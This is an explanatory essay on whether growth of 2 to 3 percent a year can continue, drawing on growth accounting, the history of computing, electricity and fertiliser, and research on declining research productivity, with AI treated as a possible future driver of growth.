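# Can economic growth of 2 to 3 percent a year persist? Past physics, the next tenfold gain and AI research

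## What does growth of 2 to 3 percent a year mean, and how long does a tenfold gain take?

Economic growth is the rise in the amount of goods and services that an economy produces. In rich countries it has averaged roughly 2 to 3 percent a year for generations, and discoveries in physics and chemistry, such as those behind the transistor, have helped to sustain it. Whether this can continue is an open question. Growth may slow because new ideas become harder to find or physical limits constrain it, it may continue at about its present pace, or it may speed up, perhaps tenfold, if artificial intelligence (AI) takes over much of the research behind it. Informed opinion varies widely. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, found both stagnation and growth above 30 percent a year plausible within this century.

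### Output and the sources of its growth

The usual measure of output is real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up all incomes, all spending on final goods and services, or the value that each industry adds to the materials it buys, as the economic historians Bolt and van Zanden explain in a chapter for the OECD. Real GDP divided by population, or GDP per person, is a better guide to living standards, because if output and population both rise by 1 percent, the average person is no better off.

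A frontier economy is one that already uses the best available technology. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, treats the richest group of countries at any given time as the frontier and, like most of the field, uses the United States to represent it. A country behind the frontier can grow very fast by adopting technology that others have already developed. In Bolt and van Zanden's tables, Japanese GDP per person rose from 3,062 dollars in 1950 to 15,484 in 1970 (in 2011 prices), or more than 8 percent a year. Once Japan had caught up, its growth became very slow. A frontier economy has nobody to copy, so it can grow only by improving its technology or by adding workers and equipment.

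Economists separate these sources with a method called growth accounting. It starts from a simple description of production,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labour, and α is a number between zero and one that measures how strongly output responds to capital. The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given combination of capital and labour. In growth rates the equation becomes a sum: the growth of output equals the growth of TFP, plus α times the growth of capital, plus (1−α) times the growth of labour.

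Suppose α is one third and, in one year, output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 0.75 percent. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for 0.5. The remaining 1.5 points are TFP growth. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, not observed directly, it includes better technology and everything else that the capital and labour terms miss, such as workers moving to firms that make better use of them.

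This sum still understates technology's contribution, because a more productive economy also invests more, and some of the new capital exists only because TFP rose. Jones rearranges the equation so that capital gets credit only where it grows faster than output. In the example it doesn't grow faster, so all of the 2.25 percent growth in output per worker is attributed to TFP. Using this version, Jones found that output per hour in American businesses grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013. TFP supplied 2.0 points of that, changes in the workforce, including more education, supplied 0.3, and extra capital supplied 0.1. TFP contributed 3.2 points a year until 1973 but only 0.8 between 1973 and 1990, for reasons that economists still dispute. Its contribution recovered to above 2 in the years around 2000, then fell to 1.1 after 2007. If TFP supplies four fifths of growth in output per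 hour, future growth depends mostly on whether people or machines keep finding better ways to produce things.

### How growth compounds

Each year's growth applies to a total that earlier growth has already enlarged. An economy growing at a rate g is (1+g)^t times its original size after t years. Setting that equal to ten and taking logarithms gives the time that a tenfold gain takes:

t = ln 10 / ln(1+g).

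With ln 2 in place of ln 10, the same formula gives the doubling time.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 116 |
| 3% | 23 | 78 |
| 10% | 7 | 24 |
| 15% | 5 | 16.5 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 9 |

The difference between 2 and 3 percent growth becomes large over time. After a century, an economy growing at 2 percent a year is about seven times its original size, and one growing at 3 percent is about nineteen times.

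The lower rows matter because people in the AI industry have forecast such rates. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite a prediction of 10 to 15 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth" is 30 percent. Moll and Imas, two economists who doubt that such rates will arrive soon, advise people to start by asking how much richer the country will be in fifteen years. Someone who answers "twice as rich" has forecast growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make the country ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. Growth would also have to climb from today's rate of about 2 percent, and the slower the early years are, the faster the later ones must be to reach the same level.

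### The historical record

For most of history, there was almost no economic growth. Jones's figures for "the West" (Western Europe plus the United States) come from the work of Angus Maddison, the economist who first assembled such figures for the whole world. The rates below are annual averages in percent, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

| Period | GDP per person | Population | Total GDP |
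|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1–1000 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 2.25 |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 2.70 |

The evidence for the early rows is thin. No country has official statistics covering all of GDP for the years before 1900, according to the notes to the Maddison data at Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, and historians often have to infer output from wages and the share of people living in towns. England has unusually good records, and the estimates for it agree on the broad picture but differ on when growth began. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used real wages and population, which are among the best measured series for the period. They reason that when land is fixed and technology stands still, wages move in the opposite direction to the number of workers.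 Plague halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Wages would have ended higher if productivity had improved in the meantime.

From these shifts, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English TFP did not grow between 1250 and 1590, then grew by about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. At 2 percent per decade, a tenfold gain takes about 1,160 years. Bolt and van Zanden date the start of growth earlier, at least for the countries around the North Sea, where they estimate that GDP per person tripled between 1347 and 1820. Even that is less than a quarter of a percent a year.

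World GDP per person grew much faster in the nineteenth century than it had before. It almost doubled between 1820 and 1900, doubled again by about 1960, and more than doubled again by 2000. In Bolt and van Zanden's tables, it passed ten times its 1820 level some time after 2000 and reached 12.5 times that level by 2016. This is the only tenfold gain in world output per person on record, and it took nearly two centuries.

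Growth at the frontier then became remarkably steady. In Jones's figures, American GDP per person rose nearly 17-fold, from around 3,000 dollars in 1870 to more than 50,000 in 2014, an average of about 2 percent a year. It fell by almost a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it had passed its old peak. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculate average growth of 1.9 percent a year from 1870 to 2024. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer all arrived in that period, but none of them permanently raised the trend. According to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, trend growth per person at the frontier has never exceeded 3 percent a year.

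The 2 percent figure is approximate. In Bolt and van Zanden's table, American GDP per person rises from 4,803 dollars in 1870 to 53,015 in 2016, or 1.7 percent a year. Part of the difference probably comes from a revision to the data. New research had put American income in 1907–09 at 26 percent above British income, and Bolt and van Zanden altered the American series to fit, which would raise the early figures and lower the growth rate that followed. In the 2023 edition of their database, they altered the British series instead. Growth of 1.7 percent rather than 2 percent adds 21 years to the time a tenfold gain takes, from 116 years to 137.

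The rate also varies over shorter spans. In Jones's figures, growth in the United States averaged 1.76 percent a year in 1870–1929, 2.50 percent in 1950–1973 and 1.72 percent in 2001–2007. Western Europe had the same long-run average as the United States in Bolt and van Zanden's tables, but its growth was much less steady: about 1 percent a year from 1870 to 1950, 4 percent over the next two decades as it caught up with American technology, and a little under 2 percent since. The steady long-run trend is largely American, and it covers a century and a half. Over longer periods growth has sped up, which some economists take as a reason to think it could do so again.

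### Total growth and growth per person

The figure of 2 to 3 percent describes growth in the total GDP of rich countries. In the West between 1900 and 2006, GDP per person grew by 1.94 percent a year and population by 0.76 percent, so total GDP grew by 2.7 percent a year. Over the whole period, total output rose more than 17-fold, while output per person rose not quite eightfold, because the population also grew.

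Population growth has been slowing in most rich countries, so this second source of growth is shrinking. If population stopped growing, a frontier economy that kept raising output per person by 2 percent a year would have total growth of 2 percent. To keep total growth at 3 percent, it would need to raise output per person faster than the United States has over any long period since 1870. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), from the budget office of the US Congress, projects that total American growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, below the usual range of 2 to 3 percent.

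### Ten times what?

People who argue about future growth often refer to a tenfold gain without saying what grows tenfold. They may mean economic output, which is what growth rates measure, energy use, which is what matters for most physical limits because the Earth has to shed the heat, or the performance of a machine, such as the number of calculations a computer chip does per second. Readers can easily mistake evidence about one of these for evidence about another.

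An imaginary economy, adapted from one in The Gradient's essay, shows how a tenfold gain in one task differs from a tenfold gain in total output. Its 100 workers make buildings, each of which needs a written plan. One worker can write one plan or put up one building a year, so 50 people write, 50 build, and the economy produces 50 buildings a year. If a machine makes writing ten times faster, fewer writers are needed, the others move to construction, and output rises to about 91 buildings, or 1.8 times as many. Making writing a hundred times faster would raise output to 99, and even instant writing could not raise it past 100, because each building would still take one worker a year to put up. Construction is a bottleneck here, an essential task that limits total output.

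Suppose that construction later becomes ten times faster as well. The same 100 workers then produce 500 buildings, ten times the original output. Energy use also depends on how much energy goes into each building. For a whole economy, the equivalent is energy intensity, the energy used per unit of real GDP. If builders have halved the energy needed per building, total energy use has risen only fivefold. If they have switched to a method that needs twice as much, energy use reaches ten times its old level when output reaches 250 buildings, five times the original number.

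## How did physics and chemistry feed past growth?

Growth accounting measures how fast TFP rises, but it cannot identify the inventions responsible. Following one technology from the laboratory to the market can help identify them. Computing is a good choice because economists have measured its cost back to when people calculated with pen and paper. Electricity and synthetic fertiliser are useful comparisons.

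### From the quantum theory of solids to AI chips

In the late 1920s physicists began to apply quantum mechanics, then a new theory of matter, to crystals, with no product in view. In 1928 Felix Bloch worked out how an electron moves through a regular lattice of atoms. In 1931 Alan Wilson used that result to explain why some solids conduct electricity and others don't. Electrons in a crystal can have energies only within certain ranges, or bands, with gaps between them. In an insulator, the electrons fill one band completely and the gap above it is too wide for them to cross. In a semiconductor such as silicon or germanium, the gap is narrow, and a tiny number of impurity atoms can supply mobile electrons, or vacancies that behave like positive charges. A manufacturer can therefore control how well the material conducts by adding impurities.

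The first product took two more decades and drew on wartime radar research. Radar receivers needed crystal detectors, so laboratories learned to purify germanium and silicon. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, wanted a replacement for the vacuum tube, which amplified signals but was bulky, ran hot and burned out. In 1945 William Shockley of Bell Labs tried and failed to control the current in a semiconductor with an external electric field. John Bardeen worked out that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the interior from the field. While studying these electrons in December 1947, Bardeen and Walter Brattain found that a small current through one gold contact on a germanium crystal could control a larger current through another contact beside it. This device was the first transistor. Hearing aids with transistors were on sale by early 1953, and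 Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, dates their introduction into computers to 1953–1956, a quarter of a century after Bloch's paper.

The integrated circuit required no new physics. Computer makers were wiring together thousands of separate transistors by hand, and every joint could fail. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments in 1958 and Robert Noyce at Fairchild in 1959 found ways to make all the parts of a circuit in a single piece of semiconductor. These chips went on sale in 1961, and the American military and space programmes bought nearly all the early ones, at prices few other customers would pay.

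Today's chips use a different device, the field-effect transistor, for which Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent in 1925. An electric field would switch the current on and off, as Shockley later hoped, but nobody could build one because of the electrons trapped at the surface. In 1959 Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng at Bell Labs succeeded by growing a thin layer of silicon dioxide on the silicon, which neutralised most of the traps. Field-effect chips reached the market in 1964, but the early ones were unreliable until engineers traced the fault to sodium contamination. The design then became the standard because it is simple, uses little power and works better in many respects as it shrinks.

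Manufacturers shrink transistors with lithography, a form of printing with light. They coat a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of the circuit onto it, wash away part of the film and etch or treat the silicon underneath, and they repeat this for dozens of layers. One exposure prints a huge number of transistors at once, so smaller transistors cost less each. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

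k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process. Engineers have improved all three terms. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, list the sizes by year: 10,000 nanometres in 1969, 1,000 in 1988 and 22 in 2012. The industry took about three years to shrink features by 30 percent until 1993, and about two years after that. Cutting each side of a transistor by 30 percent halves its area, so each of these steps doubled the number that fit on a chip. This regular doubling is Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, although companies needed more and more researchers to keep it going.

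The most advanced chipmaking machines now use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Japanese researchers projected images with this kind of light in the mid-1980s, and the first phones with chips made with it went on sale in 2019. The physical principle was clear from the start, and engineers spent most of those three decades on the light source, the mirrors and the film.

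Transistors became much cheaper as they shrank. A single transistor cost a dollar in 1960, and a chip with a billion of them now costs less than three dollars, according to Kressel's OECD essay *The end of Moore's Law?*. By 1971 Intel could fit a computer's whole central processor on one chip, called a microprocessor, and personal computers followed within a few years.

Networks drew on another line of physics. In 1917 Albert Einstein described how light can stimulate atoms to emit more light. Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960, and in 1970 the glass company Corning made a fibre clear enough to carry laser signals over long distances. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened in 1988, a year before the invention of the World Wide Web.

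AI chips came from this same industry. Companies designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw video images, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Machine learning needs the same kind of calculation, and *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes how researchers have increasingly used GPUs for it since about 2010. The transistors inside still switch current with an electric field, as in Lilienfeld's patent, but their number and arrangement have changed.

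### Electricity and fertiliser

Electrification began with Michael Faraday's discovery in 1831 that a changing magnetic field produces an electric current. Half a century later, in 1882, Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York. Factories took decades more to make full use of electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through a system of shafts and belts, and the first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and more than three quarters by the end of the 1920s. Much of the delay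 came from redesigning factories, after the physics and most of the engineering were finished.

The Haber-Bosch process reached the market much faster. Plants need nitrogen, and air is mostly nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in pairs so tightly that plants can't use them. Chemists wanted to combine it with hydrogen to make ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

The reaction runs in both directions. High pressure favours ammonia, because making it turns four molecules of gas into two. Heat favours the original gases, but the reaction is too slow to be useful at low temperatures. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a workable compromise in 1909, using a pressure near 200 atmospheres, a temperature above 500 degrees Celsius and a catalyst of osmium, a metal too rare for industrial use.

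At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch tested thousands of mixtures and found a cheap catalyst based on iron. Carl Bosch had to design a new reactor because hot hydrogen seeped into the steel walls and made them brittle until they burst. He lined the steel with soft iron and drilled small holes through the outer wall so that the hydrogen could escape. The first plant opened in 1913, only four years after Haber's demonstration. It soon supplied explosives for the First World War, and farmers adopted synthetic fertiliser on a very large scale only after the Second. An estimated 40 to 50 percent of people now depend on synthetic fertiliser for food. Much of the benefit therefore came as a larger population, which raises total GDP more than GDP per person.

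### How far did the cost of computing fall?

Nordhaus compared more than 200 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers, with a person working by hand. The table gives the cost of a million standard computations, scaled so that the person does one per second. Apart from the first row, each figure is for the median machine of its period.

| Period | Cost in 2006 dollars |
|---|---|
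| By hand | 458 |
| 1900–1939 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 26 |
| 1960–1969 | 0.034 |
| 1970–1979 | 0.0006 |
| 1980–1989 | 0.00005 |
| 1990–1999 | 0.00000002 |
| 2000–2006 | 0.0000000001 |

Mechanical calculators were a modest improvement. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as one without. Progress sped up around 1944, and from 1945 to 2006 a dollar bought about 57 percent more computing each year on average. (Nordhaus gives this as a logarithmic rate of 45 percent.) The early gains came from relays and vacuum tubes, and the transistor then let the cost keep falling for another half century.

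Progress has since slowed, more for some chips than for others. Coyle and Hampton extended the series to 2022 for central processors, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. They found that the cost of computation fell by 36 percent a year in 2000–2005, 19 percent in 2005–2015 and only 3 percent in 2015–2022 (converted here from logarithms to ordinary percentages). Part of the reason is heat, because after about 2004 engineers could no longer pack more transistors into the same area without using more power. The cost of computing on GPUs fell faster, by 17 percent a year after 2015.

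Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that the performance per dollar of the chips AI companies buy rose by 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. That is slightly below Nordhaus's postwar average, although Epoch AI used the chips' theoretical peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach.

In the six decades after 1945, computing became more than a hundred billion times cheaper. Living standards rose far more slowly. Growth of 2 percent a year multiplies GDP per person by 3.3 over sixty years.

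### Why did growth stay near 2 percent?

The main reason is that computing was a small part of the economy. To a good approximation, a sector's contribution to TFP growth is its own productivity growth times its share of output. With s for each sector's share and g for its productivity growth,

TFP growth ≈ s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + s₃g₃ + …

A sector that produces 3 percent of output and improves by 30 percent a year adds 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 percentage points to TFP growth. If productivity in the other 97 percent of the economy grows by 1 percent a year, TFP grows by about 1.9 percent. A sector improving at 30 percent a year would have to make up a third of the economy to add 10 points.

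American data fit this pattern. Semiconductors made up about 0.8 percent of business output in 1996–2004, and Byrne and colleagues credit them with 0.37 percentage points of annual TFP growth. This implies that productivity in chip making rose by about 46 percent a year. Everything they class as information technology (IT), including software and communication equipment, stayed below 7 percent of business output.

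A sector's share can also change as its product gets cheaper. Suppose the price in the first example falls by 23 percent a year, in line with productivity, but customers buy only 10 percent more each year, so spending on the product shrinks. After ten years in an economy growing at 2 percent, the sector's share has fallen from 3 percent to about 0.5 percent and its contribution to growth from 0.9 points to 0.14, even though its productivity is still rising as fast as before.

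Something similar has happened to older technologies. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle points out that people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP. Farming, which the Haber-Bosch process helped to transform, is about 1 percent of American GDP. Both remain essential, but further improvements in either can add little to measured growth.

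Computing avoided this fate for a long time because people kept finding new uses for it. Nordhaus calculates that computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000. Spending on AI chips is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, much faster than performance per dollar.

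### Solow's paradox and the surge of 1995 to 2004

For years economists could find little effect of computers in the growth figures. American output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1948 to 1973, but by only 1.2 percent from 1979 to 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Robert Solow, the economist who developed growth accounting, wrote in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The website Stand-Up Economist traced the line to a book review in the *New York Times*.

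Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists several explanations for the paradox, including that computers were only a small share of output and capital. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, calculated how much computer hardware contributed to growth through the businesses that used it. In the early 1990s the stock of hardware grew by 17 percent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 percent of total income. Multiplying the two, as growth accounting does, gives an expected contribution of only about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

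Computers' contribution to growth then jumped. Oliner and Sichel found that growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Businesses' growing use of IT added nearly half a point, and more efficient production of computers and their chips added another quarter of a point. Solow conceded in 2000 that computers now showed up in the statistics.

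Byrne and colleagues used later data to track the surge until it ended. The figures are percentage points of annual growth in output per hour in American business. "Everything else" includes other equipment, education and adjustments for the business cycle.

| Source of growth | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of IT equipment and software | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Productivity in making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
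| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Total | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

Growth doubled for nine years and then returned to exactly its old rate. IT accounts directly for about half of the rise and more than half of the fall. The rest came from a burst of growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in other industries. Growth accounting cannot show whether companies caused that burst by reorganising around their new computers or whether it had an unrelated cause.

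Economists also disagreed about the part credited to IT. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in 1999 that, after adjusting for the business cycle and changes in how statisticians measure prices, improvements in making computers explained the entire acceleration, and the use of computers in other businesses explained none of it. Michael Kiley, then a colleague of Oliner and Sichel at the Federal Reserve, estimated that computers had reduced growth since the 1970s because installing them disrupted work. Oliner and Sichel thought Kiley had overstated this effect. His method implied that spending on support and training would drop sharply once the investment boom ended, but even old computer systems need constant attention.

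### Were the great inventions a one-time wave?

Gordon (2012) suggested in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* that long-term American growth would fall to half or less of the 1.9 percent a year that the country had averaged from 1860 to 2007. He divided modern history into three industrial revolutions: steam and railways from 1750 to 1830; electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, chemicals and petroleum from 1870 to 1900; and computers, the web and mobile phones since 1960 (summarised in Econlib, 2012). In his view, the second was by far the most important, and its effects took until about 1970 to work through the economy.

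Gordon thinks it can't happen again mainly because many of its gains had a natural end. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958, and airliners have not become faster since. Indoor plumbing ended the work of carrying water, a gain that households can't repeat. Central heating and air conditioning brought rooms to a comfortable temperature, and going past it has no benefit. Computers, by comparison, gave the economy one decade of faster growth. Gordon adds six "headwinds" that would slow growth even if innovation kept its pace, among them an ageing population, a levelling off in education and high debt.

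Byrne and colleagues acknowledged that the figures for 2004–2012 support him on computers. They still expected faster growth because chips were improving quickly, and they calculated that somewhat faster progress in IT and its uses could raise growth in output per hour to about 2.5 percent a year. Growth did not reach that rate in the years that followed. *Prices of High-tech Products, Mismeasurement, and Pace of Innovation* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) puts growth in business productivity at just over half a percent a year from 2010 to 2015.

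The usual reply to Gordon is that the most important technologies take a long time to raise productivity. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI as well. Companies must first spend heavily on equipment, training and new ways of working, and productivity can stagnate or dip for a while before it rises. Fortune (2026) describes this path as a J-curve. Electrification is the classic example. It boosted American productivity about four decades after Edison's power station opened, and the boost lasted roughly ten years. Growth then slowed and later picked up again, so a lull after the first computer boom need not mean that the technology is exhausted. Coyle and Hampton's results also fit this view.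 Computing kept getting cheaper through the slowdown, and they conclude that a lack of the skills and organisation needed to use it held businesses back.

The reply is weak because it sets no deadline, so almost any disappointing decade can pass for the bottom of a J-curve. Gordon has at least agreed on a test with Erik Brynjolfsson, a leading proponent of the late-payoff view, and *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes it. Brynjolfsson wins their bet if American business productivity grows by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from 2020 to 2029. Even if he wins, growth would be within its normal historical range.

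During the surge of 1995–2004, American output per hour grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster than its long-run average, which Byrne and colleagues put at 2¼ percent a year from 1889 to 2012. After nine years, output per hour was about 7 percent higher than it would have been with average growth, a gain equal to about three years of average growth.

Yet if IT had contributed nothing and everything else had stayed the same, output per hour would have grown by about 0.8 percent a year in 1974–1995 and 0.9 percent in 2004–2012, roughly half the actual rate. Large advances in physics and chemistry have kept growth going as the gains from older inventions shrank. The few times these advances raised growth well above 2 percent, the effect lasted about a decade.

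## Is discovery getting harder, and would growth slow without AI?

If each discovery takes more work than the last, keeping growth near 2 percent a year needs an ever larger research effort, and growth will slow once the effort stops expanding.

### The record in physics and chemistry

In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own fields. *Science is getting harder*, an essay on such measures, gives the example of a physicist choosing between the Compton effect and giant magnetoresistance. The Compton effect, a change in the wavelength of X-rays when they bounce off electrons, won the prize in 1927. Giant magnetoresistance, a large change in a material's electrical resistance in a magnetic field, won in 2007. In physics, 93 researchers at leading universities judged 1,370 pairs.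 Collison and Nielsen then calculated how likely a discovery from each decade was to win a comparison.

Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was developed, above those of the decades that followed, and ratings recovered only partly in the 1960s. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the 20th century were rated slightly higher than those from the first. The number of scientists grew many times over in that period, so even these two fields got little more from a much larger workforce.

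The results stop at the end of the 1980s because by 2018 only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize, too few to rate, as Collison and Nielsen explain in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They took the shortage as a further sign of decline, but it is weak evidence because the prizes have since begun to catch up. The chemistry prize went to CRISPR gene editing (from 2012) in 2020 and partly to the protein-prediction program AlphaFold in 2024. The wait between discovery and prize has certainly grown. Before the 1970s, about 90 percent of prizes went to work from the previous twenty years, but by 2015 only about half did. Recent discoveries may be less impressive, or the committees may have a long queue of older ones to get through.

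The survey also measured importance to science, which is different from economic value. Giant magnetoresistance made much denser hard disks possible, while physicists value the Compton effect mainly as evidence that light behaves like particles. A physicist who prefers the Compton effect isn't judging which discovery did more for GDP.

*Exploration of the Chemical Space and Its Three Historical Regimes* (Llanos et al., 2019) used a database of the chemical literature to count the new compounds that chemists reported each year from 1800 to 2015. The annual number grew by about 4.4 percent a year, doubling every 16 years and rising tenfold every 53. The world wars interrupted this growth, but neither they nor any new theory changed the long-run rate. However, the count gives every compound the same weight, and most never find a use. There were also far more chemists at the end of the period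 than at the beginning. Compounds per chemist may have held up, but the growth rate divided by the number of chemists must have fallen, so whether chemistry became less productive depends on which measure is used.

Citations allow a much larger test. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, analysed almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They wanted to know whether later authors treated a paper as a fresh starting point or as one more addition to existing work. For each paper they looked at everything published in the next five years and counted F, the later papers that cite it but none of the works it cites; B, those that cite both; and R, those that cite only the earlier works. The score is

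CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only its sources, the score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. In the physical sciences the average fell almost to zero between 1945 and 2010. Among patents it fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of that decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R must be zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. The data contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, but a bug in the plotting software left them out of the published charts of the scores. When Holst and colleagues removed them from the analysis, the decline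 almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

They also checked the original documents for a random sample of entries with no recorded references, and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did have references. Such gaps are more common in older records, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. When they shuffled the citations at random but kept each paper's number of references, the average fell in almost the same way. The citation record therefore provides little evidence of a decline in science, but some evidence of a decline in patented technology.

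### How much research does growth take?

None of these studies measures the work behind each discovery. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to do so by comparing progress with effort. They define research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of a technology / number of researchers.

They mostly estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of skilled workers, so that higher pay does not count as more research. If 1,000 researchers used to raise a technology's performance by 5 percent a year and it now takes 10,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen tenfold.

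Moore's law is the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a steady 35 percent a year (in logarithmic terms) from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or about 7 percent a year. That estimate counts all R&D at the main chip companies. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the part devoted to semiconductors, effort rose eightfold, which implies a smaller fall in productivity.

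Crop yields follow the same pattern, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports in a critical account of the research. Yields of major American crops grew by an average of 1.5 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, with no lasting acceleration, while research aimed at raising them increased six- to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the years of life saved as death rates from particular diseases fell, and effort by the number of publications and clinical trials. For heart disease and several types of cancer, research productivity fell by factors of 1.2 to 25.

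We can't tell from these cases alone whether growth will slow, because every technology matures eventually and new ones may take over, as the transistor did when the vacuum tube stopped improving. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the whole American economy, using TFP growth as the measure of progress. Research effort has risen roughly 20-fold since the 1930s, but TFP growth is slower now than then. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that rate of decline, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep TFP growth constant.

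### Is a constant percentage the right yardstick?

Critics object that these results follow from the choice to measure progress in percentages. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues use the same chip data to calculate research productivity in both absolute and percentage terms. In 2014 engineers were adding transistors to each new generation of chips more than a million times faster than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage.

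Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, has defended measuring progress in percentages, and the blog Slate Star Codex summarises his argument. A material that makes transistors 5 percent smaller in one direction lets about 5 percent more of them fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. Many improvements to chips do work like this. But in medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in years of life instead of percentages, because life expectancy had been rising by a roughly constant number of years. Guzey and colleagues point out that medical research would appear to have become slightly more productive between 1975 and 2006 if each extra year of life were assumed to take more ideas than the last.

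It is unclear whether ideas are getting harder to find, because nobody has a natural unit for counting them. Bloom and colleagues write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" That is the question that matters for forecasting economic growth, because growth is measured in percentages. Their figures show that each percentage point of growth now takes much more research than it used to.

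The objection to using TFP is more serious. TFP is a remainder, so recessions and badly run companies also affect it. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while Intel's processors went from 3,500 transistors to 134,000 and average crop yields rose by 16 percent. Italian TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although the country had half a century of new technology to use. TFP is therefore a poor guide to invention over a decade or in a single country. This matters less for a comparison that covers seventy years in the frontier economy, but the factor of 41 is still imprecise.

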